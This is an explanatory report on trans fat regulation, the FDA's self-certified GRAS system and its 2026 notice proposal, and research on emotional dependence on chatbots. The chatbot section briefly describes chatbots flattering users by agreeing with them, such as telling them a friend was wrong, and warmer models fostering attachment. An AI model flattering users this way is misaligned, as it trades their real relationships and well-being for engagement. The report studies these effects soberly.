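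It is harder to say how much of the fall the label caused, mainly because other pressures, including lawsuits and local bans, were growing at the same time. *Trans Fat Intake and Its Dietary Sources in General Populations Worldwide*, a review covering 29 countries, found that intake had dropped substantially in almost all of them over 20 years, under a mixture of voluntary action, labelling and legal limits. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a free-market think tank, argued that companies were responding to consumer demand and that a federal ban was unnecessary, as The Intercept (2015) reported. But many consumers had never heard of trans fat before the 2003 rule, so they could hardly have demanded less of it before then.

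### Limits in Denmark and New York

Denmark limited industrial trans fat by law instead of relying on shoppers to avoid it. In 2003 it became the first country to do so, allowing no more than 2 grams per 100 grams of fat, according to *Margarines and Fast-Food French Fries*. The limit applied to all processed food and almost eliminated industrial trans fat from the Danish diet.

New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants, where packet labels don't help customers. Its health department first asked restaurants to stop using trans fat voluntarily, but *Cholesterol control beyond the clinic* reports that the proportion using it did not fall. In December 2006 the city's Board of Health made the change compulsory. The rule took effect in two stages, according to NYC Food Policy Center's *Three Years After FDA Released Its Determination*. From July 2007 restaurants could no longer fry with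 PHOs, or use them as spreads, if these contained half a gram or more of trans fat per serving. A year later the limit extended to all their food, including the doughs and batters that are hardest to fry without PHOs. The FDA cites estimates that 50% of the city's restaurants avoided industrial trans fat in 2005 and 98% by 2008.

### The burden of proof

American law requires the FDA to approve a food additive before sale, unless its use is generally recognised as safe (GRAS) by qualified experts. For an ingredient in use before 1958, a long history of people eating it can support that recognition. The FDA had never listed the most common partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs), made from soybean and cottonseed oil, as GRAS. Food companies had decided for themselves that these oils were GRAS because they were in use before 1958. The FDA had formally affirmed the GRAS status of two less common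 PHOs, made from rapeseed oil and from menhaden, a fish.

This made PHOs easier to remove. General recognition requires a consensus among experts that a substance is safe, though not unanimity, and new evidence can end that consensus at any time. To revoke the GRAS status of PHOs, the FDA therefore had to show only that experts no longer generally agreed they were safe, not that they were harmful. Any company that wanted to keep using PHOs would then have to show a reasonable certainty that its particular use was harmless.

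The 1995 review called the evidence equivocal, which was a reason to wait in the argument over labelling, but under the GRAS standard a real dispute among experts is a reason to withdraw the exemption. Willett and Ascherio had already published their case for a causal link in 1994, so the FDA could arguably have reached its conclusion up to twenty years earlier.

CSPI asked the FDA to revoke the status in 2004. Kummerow, who had issued his first warning in 1957, filed his own petition in 2009. Yates reports that Kummerow sued four years later because he had received no decision, and that the FDA announced its tentative determination within three months. The timing suggests that the lawsuit hastened the announcement, but it was probably not the only cause, since the agency had already updated its estimates of trans fat intake in 2010 and 2012, partly to help review the two petitions.

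### Industry's objections

The FDA received more than 6,000 comments, most of them form letters. It answered the main arguments in its final determination, published in the Federal Register in June 2015. Some opponents said the FDA had to show a "severe conflict" among experts, a phrase from its own 2013 notice. The FDA replied that a genuine dispute was enough. Others said experts had not agreed that very small amounts were unsafe. The FDA replied that it needed only to find that experts had not agreed such amounts were safe.

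That settled the legal question, but the scientific one was harder. By then Americans got only about 0.5% of their calories from industrial trans fat, and critics said the trials had not been designed to test such low doses. The FDA cited a 2010 analysis of 23 feeding trials with 28 different doses, the lowest being 0.4% of calories. Across this and similar analyses, LDL rose by 0.038 to 0.049 millimoles per litre for each percentage point of calories that came from trans fat instead of an unsaturated fat such as oleic acid. The FDA saw no sign of a threshold below which trans fat was safe.

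Critics also complained that some researchers had forced their line through zero. The FDA correctly replied that eating no trans fat must produce no effect, but a curve can pass through zero too. At 0.5% of calories, the expected rise in LDL is only about 0.02. The 1990 Dutch trial had a margin of error of about 0.085 either way, so a similar trial would need roughly 18 times as many people, more than a thousand, just to shrink that margin to the size of the effect. The FDA knew of an unpublished analysis suggesting that the relation might not be a straight line, but gave it little weight because general recognition of safety must rest on published evidence and expert consensus. A straight line was a reasonable assumption, but the trials could not firmly establish it at the lowest doses, and under the GRAS standard the remaining uncertainty counted against PHOs.

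Several commenters doubted that such small changes mattered to health. The FDA replied that they would still prevent many heart attacks across the population. It used four methods to estimate the number of deaths that removing the remaining trans fat would prevent each year:

| Basis of the estimate | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|
| LDL alone | 490 to 3,120 |
| LDL and HDL | 3,830 to 6,460 |
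| A wider set of blood markers, or disease in cohort studies (two methods) | 7,740 to 22,770 |

These figures are based on replacing the trans fat with other fatty acids. In a second set of calculations, based on replacing whole oils, the method that used LDL alone predicted that a few highly saturated substitutes would increase the risk of heart disease. The FDA still expected a benefit, because the other three methods showed one and because manufacturers had generally not increased saturated fat much when they removed PHOs.

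Industry also argued that Congress had chosen labelling to deal with nutrients that contribute to chronic disease. The FDA replied that it had the power to require labelling or to restrict the ingredient, and could choose between them. It could not keep partially hydrogenated oils legal on the grounds that companies depended on them, because the "generally recognized as safe" standard does not allow for that.

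The practical objections influenced the timetable more. Farmers must plant oilseed crops about 18 months before manufacturers can use the oil, bakers had trouble replacing solid shortenings, and some small businesses asked for at least five years. Requests ranged from an immediate ban to a delay of more than a decade, and the FDA allowed three years. It estimated that removing PHOs would cost $6.2 billion over 20 years and bring $140 billion in benefits. The benefit estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval from $11 billion to $440 billion, but even the low end of that interval equalled the highest estimate of the cost.

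### The last uses

The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, petitioned the FDA in October 2015 to allow certain limited uses of partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs), and amended the petition in March 2017. The FDA's *Grocery Manufacturers Association; Denial of Food Additive Petition* (2018) rejected the request because the association had not supplied enough information to show that these uses were safe. The decision came in May 2018, only a month before the main deadline, so the FDA gave manufacturers another year to replace PHOs in the uses covered by the petition. It also let shops sell existing stock until January 2020 for most products and January 2021 for the rest.

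A few uses had separate legal protection because federal officials had authorised them before 1958, and these "prior sanctions" did not depend on GRAS status. In 2013 the FDA said it knew of none for PHOs, but it later concluded that they existed for margarine, shortening, bread, rolls and buns. The FDA's *Direct Final Rule to Revoke Use of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in Foods* revoked them because these uses "may be injurious to health", so here the agency made a finding about harm and not just about consensus. The same rule removed PHOs from the official recipes for peanut butter and canned tuna, and ended the GRAS status of partially hydrogenated rapeseed and menhaden oils. The FDA expected it to affect less than 2% of food products. Nobody submitted a significant objection, according to FDA (2023), and the rule took effect on 22 December 2023.

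### Did the bans save lives?

New York's ban created a natural experiment because some counties in the state adopted similar rules and others did not. CSPI's *Peter's Memo* summarises a 2017 study that found that, within three years, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes fell 6.2% more in counties with bans than in those without. An earlier study attributed a 4.5% reduction in deaths from heart disease to the bans. Comparing changes between counties rules out anything that affected them all equally, as national labelling may have done. But counties that restrict trans fat may also do more to discourage smoking or improve medical care, which could explain part of the difference.

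The FDA's four methods provide a rough check on these results. According to the cohort studies, removing trans fat worth 0.5% of calories, or about one gram a day, reduces coronary heart disease by 4.2% to 6.0%. A 4.5% fall in deaths is plausible if the bans reduced average intake by about a gram a day. According to the method based on LDL alone, the same reduction lowers the risk by at most 0.8%. A 4.5% fall would then require removing more trans fat than the average American was eating even in 2003. So either trans fat also harms the heart in ways other than raising LDL, or the New York figures include the effects of something else.

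Researchers estimated that in the first three years of Denmark's limit on trans fat, deaths from heart disease fell by 4.3% more than they would have without it, or by about 770 deaths a year. The limit covered the whole country, so no Danish region could serve as a comparison, and the result depends on how well the researchers estimated what would have happened without the limit. They stopped at three years because Denmark introduced anti-smoking laws in 2007, which would have made the two effects hard to separate, so the study could not show any benefit that takes longer to appear.

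CSPI acknowledges that the New York studies were not designed to prove cause and effect and that their results may not apply elsewhere. It still extrapolates from the fall in deaths, and estimates about 40,200 fewer deaths a year nationwide. This is well above the FDA's highest estimate of the deaths that would be prevented by removing the trans fat that remained in 2012, partly because Americans ate more trans fat when New York introduced its ban.

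CSPI was also assessing a policy it had spent two decades promoting. Wootan, Amico and colleagues' detailed history of the campaign (2021) has the same problem. Margo Wootan directed nutrition policy at CSPI, and Willett is a co-author. The history draws partly on the campaigners' own strategy documents and notes of meetings with the FDA, so it includes details that an outsider could not easily obtain. But its estimate that removing trans fat prevents 50,000 premature deaths a year, and its account of which tactics worked, come from people with a stake in those findings. Schleifer, who studied the companies' letters, gives more weight to their commercial reasons for changing.

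Other countries have followed unevenly. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) called for the elimination of industrial trans fat worldwide by 2023. According to *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic*, the WHO recommends either a limit like Denmark's on all foods or a ban on partially hydrogenated oils. In the latest WHO count cited in *Assessment of the Presence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils (PHOs)*, published in March 2025, 69 countries regulate trans fat in some way. Of these, 53 have rules this strong, a little over a quarter of the WHO's 194 member states.

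## When manufacturers judge their own ingredients safe

The GRAS exemption, which let food companies use PHOs for decades without FDA approval, still allows a company to sell a new ingredient without telling the government about it. The manufacturer judges the safety of its own product, much as AI companies do, and nearly seventy years of experience give some idea of which harms are discovered under such a system.

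### What the law requires

Congress began requiring approval for food additives in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *Food Safety* (2010). The company submits a petition to the FDA with its evidence, the public can comment, and if the FDA finds the additive safe, it issues a regulation listing the permitted uses. "Safe" here means a reasonable certainty that the intended use will do no harm, since nobody can prove absolute safety.

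Putting salt and vinegar through this procedure would have made little sense, so Congress excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use. A substance that was in food before 1958 can qualify on its history of use, as companies claimed for PHOs. According to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, a newer substance needs scientific evidence of the same quantity and quality as the agency would require for an additive. Experts in the field must generally accept this evidence, which ordinarily has to be in published studies, although unpublished work can support it.

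The exemption for ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) is much easier to use in practice than the additive process, because the company itself decides whether its ingredient qualifies. The formal test is harder than the one for additives, since the company must show both that the ingredient is safe and that experts already agree it is. Secret data therefore cannot make a use GRAS, however good they are.

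GRAS status also applies to a particular use of a substance, not to the substance in general. The FDA has affirmed that caffeine is GRAS in cola-type drinks, for example, but a brewer who wants to add it to beer has to establish separately that it is GRAS for that use.

A company first decides which foods will contain the ingredient and at what level, then gathers evidence on that use. According to GAO, it can show that experts agree by assembling scientific reviews, citing an authoritative body such as the National Academies, or convening an expert panel. The panel's members may be the company's own staff or outsiders it pays. Once the company concludes that the use is GRAS, it can start selling. It can lawfully do so without notifying the FDA, in which case its decision is called an independent GRAS conclusion.

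### How notices became voluntary

The FDA once did more of this work itself. It published a list of GRAS substances in 1959, but said that a complete list was impracticable. In the late 1960s new research raised doubts about cyclamates, sweeteners that the FDA had considered GRAS and later banned, and in 1969 the president ordered a review of the substances already in use. From 1972 companies could also ask the FDA to affirm that a use was GRAS. For each request, the FDA reviewed the substance's safety in full, invited public comments and published a detailed explanation of its decision.

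That took a lot of staff time. In April 1997 the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997) proposed a simpler scheme, in which a company could send the agency a notice explaining its conclusion and receive a letter in reply. The FDA hoped this would encourage more companies to notify it. It ran the scheme on an interim basis for 19 years and made it final in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016).

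The FDA can respond in its letter in one of three ways. It may say that it has no questions about the company's conclusion, which is not an official finding that the use is GRAS. It may say that the notice does not provide a sufficient basis for the conclusion. Or it may confirm that it has stopped its evaluation at the company's request.

The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, a 2026 economic analysis for a new proposal, counts 1,309 notices filed between February 1998 and March 2025.

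| Outcome | Notices | Share of all notices | Share of completed notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 961 | 73.4% | 79.1% |
| Dropped at the company's request | 231 | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Insufficient basis | 23 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Still pending | 94 | 7.2% | – |

The FDA formally rejected about one in 53 completed notices, while companies dropped ten times as many. Companies dropped 39% of completed notices for animal food (28 of 71), compared with 18% for human food.

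When a company drops a notice, the FDA makes no formal finding and doesn't issue a "no questions" letter. The company can lose sales without that letter, because food manufacturers often require or prefer ingredients that the agency has reviewed. The FDA also lists the dropped notice on its website, where customers and competitors can see it. But the company may keep selling the ingredient, and according to GAO, it may do so even after the FDA has found its notice insufficient. To get the ingredient off the market, the agency has to conclude that the use is not GRAS and then take action against it as an unapproved additive.

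A withdrawn notice doesn't prove that an ingredient is dangerous either. GAO reports that the FDA may suggest withdrawal when a company fails to answer its questions. Companies had withdrawn 41 notices from the scheme's first eleven years and refiled 16 of them. Some of the others may have involved unsafe ingredients, but the totals don't show how many.

### The conclusions nobody reports

The FDA does not know how many independent GRAS conclusions companies have made. Its economic analysis assumes that between 1,000 and 3,000 substances now in use rest on them. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study whose authors interviewed people in the food industry and reviewed public notices. The upper figure is the agency's own assumption, and it uses the midpoint of 2,000 for its main estimate. On that estimate, the share of GRAS conclusions that companies have reported is

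1,309 / (1,309 + 2,000) ≈ 40%

With 1,000 unreported substances, the share would be 57%, and with 3,000 it would be 30%. All three figures are rough, partly because companies sometimes file more than one notice for the same substance.

They also leave out flavourings. A standing panel of the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade group, has evaluated 3,016 substances. FDA regulations authorise 1,256 of these as flavours and prohibit 20. The other 1,740 rely on the panel's judgement. The association reports the panel's decisions to the FDA, so the agency at least knows that these substances exist, but does not review the decisions.

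About 21% of completed notices ended without a "no questions" letter. If 2,000 unreported conclusions had been submitted and the same proportion had failed to get one, that would be about 420 conclusions. But the unreported conclusions may be better or worse than the reported ones. A company with weak evidence has a reason to avoid review. However, one international food company told GAO that it made about five unreported conclusions a year, usually for new uses of substances that were already GRAS for another use, and many of those may be harmless. The FDA says it is uncertain whether companies that did not file notices would need more data than those that did.

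### Who sat on the panels

When a company doesn't notify the FDA, its customers depend entirely on the people it chose to assess the ingredient. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made the safety decision in 451 notices that companies did send to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. It was made by an employee of the manufacturer in 101 cases (22.4%), an employee of a consulting firm in 60 (13.3%), and an expert panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultant in the other 290 (64.3%). No company used a standing panel chosen by a third party, which the researchers considered the arrangement least likely to create a conflict of interest.

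The 290 panels had 1,004 seats and 216 members, an average of fewer than five seats per member. Ten members held 433 of the seats (43%), and one of them served on 128 panels. Of the 290 panels, 225 (78%) included at least one of the ten.

The researchers acknowledge that this concentration, though it would worry most people, doesn't show that any panel reached the wrong answer. They classified panellists by who had chosen and employed them, and did not check the quality of the decisions. A consultant who hopes for another invitation has a reason to please the client, but may also know the safety criteria better than a newcomer and has a reputation to lose if an ingredient makes people ill.

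Experts disagree about whether companies could easily find other experts. Two food scientists told GAO that few people are qualified for these panels, so some panelists will inevitably have ties to industry. Neltner and colleagues doubt that the pool is so small, and point out that the Institute of Food Technologists had certified 1,200 food scientists. That only partly answers the concern, because a panel also needs toxicologists, and a certificate in food science does not make someone an expert in long-term toxicity.

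The study could cover only conclusions that companies chose to report, and nobody has comparable records for the rest. In 2010 GAO found that the FDA had strict rules on financial conflicts for its own advisers but no guidance for company panels. The FDA has since published advice on convening them, but Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) concluded in *Out of balance* that conflicts of interest persisted.

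### Tara flour, and a slower harm

Acute harms can bring an unreported ingredient to the FDA's attention. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who drank caffeinated alcoholic drinks, the agency asked four manufacturers whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was GRAS. None had. The FDA warned all four, and they appear to have removed the caffeine. Neltner and colleagues found no other occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the agency asked to see a GRAS conclusion that it had not already received.

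A more recent case involved tara flour, which comes from the seeds of a South American tree. *What additives are in your food?* (Kim, 2026) describes a 2022 outbreak of illness that put 133 people in hospital after they ate plant-based "crumbles" made by the company Daily Harvest. Investigators eventually linked the outbreak to products containing tara flour. The FDA later determined that the flour did not meet the GRAS standard and classified it as an unapproved additive.

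Many customers of one company fell ill after eating the same product, so people realised that something was wrong without a GRAS notice. But a notice might have prevented the outbreak. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who is now president of CSPI, told Kim that the data in it might have given the agency a reason to object. A notice might also have shortened the search for the cause.

Suppose that tara flour had made nobody acutely ill but had raised the yearly risk of a common disease from 5% to 5.25%, as in the worked example at the start. If three million Americans ate it regularly, 7,500 more of them would develop the disease every year. That is more than fifty times the number who went to hospital in 2022, but their doctors would have no reason to ask about flour.

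To detect such an effect, researchers would have to know who ate the ingredient and how much. Willett's group could estimate the nurses' intake of trans fat because chemists knew it was in margarine and could measure it. Researchers can't make such estimates for an ingredient they don't know about. GAO warned in 2010 that health authorities would find it difficult, if not impossible, to trace a problem to one GRAS substance among the many ingredients in a food, especially if the FDA doesn't know that companies are using it.

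Without a full record, the agency also knows less about people's total intake. If four companies each add the same substance to a different food, and each food supplies 50 milligrams a day, someone who eats all four gets 200 milligrams. Each company may have judged its own 50 milligrams safe without assessing the total.

A notice would help with both of these problems, but it contains only the evidence available when the company files, which may not show an effect that takes twenty years to appear. Somebody therefore has to review the ingredient again later. FDA regulations require the agency to reconsider GRAS status as new scientific information emerges, but GAO found that it had not done so systematically since the 1980s. FDA officials said they followed the literature and could reopen individual cases. Yet the agency had decided only one of 11 citizen petitions about GRAS substances filed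 between 2004 and 2008, including ones on salt and trans fat. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the agency had dealt with only a few of the auditors' criticisms.

### The case for the exemption

Requiring approval would be slower and would delay harmless ingredients too. From 2005 to 2008, the FDA met its 180-day target for only 44% of the notices it completed. Companies could sell their ingredients in the meantime, so the delays did limited damage. If the ingredients had needed approval, more than half would have waited longer than six months, including any that would have replaced something worse. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* that Congress created the exemption so that the food supply could function without the FDA clearing every safe substance in advance.

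Flexibility also gives the regulator's toxicologists more time for substances more dangerous than harmless flavourings. FDA officials told GAO that they were not greatly concerned about the substances missing from their database, because GRAS substances generally pose a relatively low risk. Lurie, who wants stricter rules, told Kim that the government's focus on additives could distract people from sodium, added sugar and saturated fat, which are probably more likely to kill them.

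No one has measured a death toll from independent GRAS conclusions. In its economic analysis, the FDA says it lacks the data to estimate the benefits of requiring manufacturers to notify it of these conclusions, and it asks the public for information on illness and deaths. Defenders of the system can reasonably say that changing it should not be a priority when it has no measured victims.

If unreported ingredients often caused sudden, severe illness, more outbreaks like the one in 2022 would probably have come to light, so the lack of them is some reassurance. It is much less reassuring about slow harms, because nobody has recorded who ate what. Like these ingredients, partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) had no measured death toll for most of the twentieth century.

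### The 2026 proposal

In 2010, GAO recommended that the FDA find a way to require basic information about every GRAS conclusion. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, published on 11 August 2026, proposes such a requirement. A company would have to send the FDA a notice before marketing a substance based on its own GRAS conclusion, unless an exception applied. The exceptions include uses that already have a "no questions" letter or appear in an FDA regulation.

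| | Additive petition | GRAS today | GRAS under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell the FDA? | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Must it wait for a decision? | Yes | No | No |
| Who judges safety before sale? | The FDA | The company | The company |
| What follows if it does not file? | The sale is unlawful | Nothing | The FDA may review the substance sooner |

According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the FDA would take up to 45 days to decide whether a notice was complete enough to file. It would then have 180 days to evaluate the notice, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. The whole process could therefore take 405 days, and the company could sell the ingredient throughout.

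Under the proposal, a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would not have met the requirement. But the penalty is mild. The FDA says it would consider a missing notice when choosing which substances to review, but does not claim that the omission would make a food illegal. Its plans were tougher a month earlier. Venable's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* (2026) describes an official agenda entry under which the agency would presume that a substance was not GRAS until the company had met the requirement. Lurie told Kim that the published version is not really mandatory, because nothing forces companies to report and staying silent under the old system has suited them well.

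Substances already on the market would have an easier route. Within a year of the rule taking effect, a company could make a streamlined submission that would not require safety data. The company would have to give its name and address, the name of the substance, the foods that contain it, the amounts and purposes of use, evidence that the substance was already on sale, and the number of any notice it had previously dropped for the same use. A use that the FDA had already found insufficient or not GRAS could not take this route.

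The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook objected to Kim that the FDA would be asking for no evidence or explanation. That criticism is fair if the aim is to judge safety at once. But a public list of which substances are in which foods, and at what levels, would help detect slow harms even without the safety data. It would give epidemiologists a starting point for estimating exposure, which they now lack for unreported substances.

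The FDA expects about 6,740 streamlined submissions, but the number could range from 2,740 to 13,740. It estimates that checking them before posting would cost $22.9 million, and posting would not mean that it had assessed the ingredients' safety. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle asked in Kim's article who would review the notices after a fifth of the agency's staff had left or lost their jobs. The law firm Haynes Boone, writing from the industry's side in *Your Review and Input is Needed* (2026), also questions whether the agency will have the resources to avoid delays and bottlenecks.

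The paperwork is fairly cheap for companies. The FDA assumes that a full notice takes 180 hours to prepare at $65.59 an hour, or about $11,800, and that a streamlined submission takes 31.5 hours, or about $2,070. These figures don't include translation or new experiments. The agency estimates the rule's total cost to companies and itself at about $10.5 million a year over ten years, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million.

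The FDA has not quantified the benefits, so it cannot show that they exceed this cost. But American agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so at the central estimate the rule would need to prevent only about one death a year to justify its cost. The true cost could be higher, because the estimate does not fully cover new safety studies or the removal of ingredients that the FDA questions.

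### Whether the FDA can require notices

The FDA acknowledges that it has no authority to require approval of GRAS substances before sale. Its authority to require notices is disputed, partly because of its own earlier statements. In 2016 it agreed that it lacked "express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices", but Food Safety Magazine points out that the agency also left open the possibility that it might have the power to require them.

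The agency now relies on its duty to keep unapproved additives out of food and on its general power to make rules for the "efficient enforcement" of the law. It argues that it cannot tell which substances are wrongly treated as exempt if it doesn't know what they are. Opponents reply that Congress exempted these substances and never asked companies to report them. According to *Self-GRAS No More?*, the law firm AGG expects a serious court challenge and thinks it could delay the rule.

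JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* recounts that on 30 September 2021 a federal court in New York upheld the voluntary notice system because the law could reasonably be read to permit it. That ruling leaves open whether the law also allows the FDA to require notices. However, in 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law and decide its meaning themselves. The FDA would therefore have to persuade a court that its new reading is the best one, after telling the public for years that notices were voluntary.

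Congress could settle the matter by changing the law. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. asked Congress for more authority when he announced the proposal, and members have introduced several bills. Patricia Zettler, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, told Kim that calling the exemption a loophole can obscure that Congress designed it.

Meanwhile, the FDA is continuing with its own rule, which officials defended at a webinar on 15 October (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The agency must consider public comments, due by 9 December 2026, before it issues a final rule, and Zettler thinks even 2027 would be fast for that. The rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would have another 18 months before notices became compulsory. If the FDA published it on 1 July 2027 and it survived in court,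 the requirement would begin around the end of February 2029, 19 years after GAO recommended one.

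## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Unlike a heart attack, emotional dependence on a chatbot has no agreed diagnosis that would appear in medical records, so researchers have to decide what to measure before they can look for a cause. Some of their disagreements about the harm come from measuring different things.

### How dependence could form

A chatbot is available at any hour, will discuss a subject for as long as the user likes, and needs no support in return. This can help someone who has nobody else to talk to, but it could also make other people seem not worth the effort. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI take the place of more rewarding ones with people.

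A chatbot's tendency to agree with users may add to its appeal. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a friend may be told that the friend was wrong, which is pleasant but does nothing to repair the friendship. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may also seem to know the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes companion-app users who increasingly turned to the chatbot for reassurance after confiding in it, and who were upset when its behaviour changed. Other users have been similarly upset when a company withdrew a model.

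Using a chatbot can reduce people's contact with others even if they don't become attached to it. For example, someone who asks an assistant for a recipe may not phone the relative who used to give them recipes.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most studies rely on questionnaires. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has versions with 20, eight and three questions. In the shortest, people report how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, which gives a total score between 3 and 9. The Lubben scale covers friends and relatives whom a person sees or can call on for help. Neither scale mentions AI, so researchers add scales of emotional dependence and problematic use, mostly adapted from work on human relationships and other technologies.

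Those adapted scales are the weakest part of the evidence. Missing a chatbot when it is unavailable may be a sign of dependence, but people also miss a good therapist. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Loneliness scales have a longer record, but they do not measure dependence, since a contented user may be highly dependent and a lonely one may hardly use AI.

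### Heavy use in a four-week trial

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Each group combined one mode (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

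The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot was responsible.

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact. This was true whatever their group, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But this comparison was observational, because participants chose how long to talk and the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation.

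Adjusting for starting scores does not account for events during the study. Suppose two participants are equally lonely on the first day and one goes through a break-up in the second week. That person may talk to the chatbot more and finish the study lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours, because participants averaged just over five minutes a day and even the most active averaged less than 28.

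Lonely people seem more likely to seek out chatbots. In a French survey by the research institute CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI for emotional or social purposes said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. This difference could come from chatbots making people lonely, lonely people choosing chatbots, or both.

### A year of loneliness surveys

Following people over time can help establish whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. They tested whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use.

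People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. However, chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on that measure did go on to use chatbots more.

Both results could be correct. Someone may feel emotionally isolated within months while still having the same friends. The broader measure was also more stable, so there was less change for chatbot use to predict. But a bad week can easily affect someone's answer to a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Even when chatbot use comes first, something else, such as moving to a new city, may have caused both changes.

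### Varying the dose of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by changing the chatbot itself. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, known as a steering vector, that made the model more relationship-seeking, so that it joked, expressed simulated emotion and showed an interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this vector with multipliers from −1 to +1, they created five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to extremely warm.

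They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warmer versions left people 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder ones did, and increased their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Memory made almost no difference, although it might seem likely to increase attachment.

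Attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at a warmth multiplier of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the model may have seemed excessive. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about 0.28 and that newer models were becoming warmer. The FDA used a straight line for trans fat, in which less was always better. Because attachment instead peaked at moderate warmth, a rule that banned only the most effusive chatbots might leave companies free to sell those that people become most attached to.

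Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. They found it in 23.0% of participants, which is less than would be expected by chance. Sadness at parting, the measure of wanting, rose in about 68% of participants, and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes had been unrelated, 0.68 × 0.41, or about 28%, would have shown both. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

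The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, one more showed this pattern, or about 4 in every 100. The figure was one in 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. These numbers describe a pattern of ratings over four weeks, not a disorder.

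The effects on health were much smaller. Warmer models neither improved nor worsened emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval of only 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) either way. People who discussed personal matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, people who had a month of political conversations showed a small improvement in emotional health, while those who had personal conversations showed none. This suggests that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

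### Short-term relief

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. The conversations lasted 15 minutes, and a friendly, empathetic chatbot helped more than one that was merely useful (Knowledge at Wharton, *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*). Participants who talked to the companion every day for a week also reported feeling better after using it.

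That relief matters to someone who is alone tonight, but it may not lead to lasting improvement. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students exchanged messages with a supportive chatbot or another student, or wrote a short journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The chatbot users were also less likely than the paired students to continue afterwards, which would be surprising if the chatbot were highly addictive.

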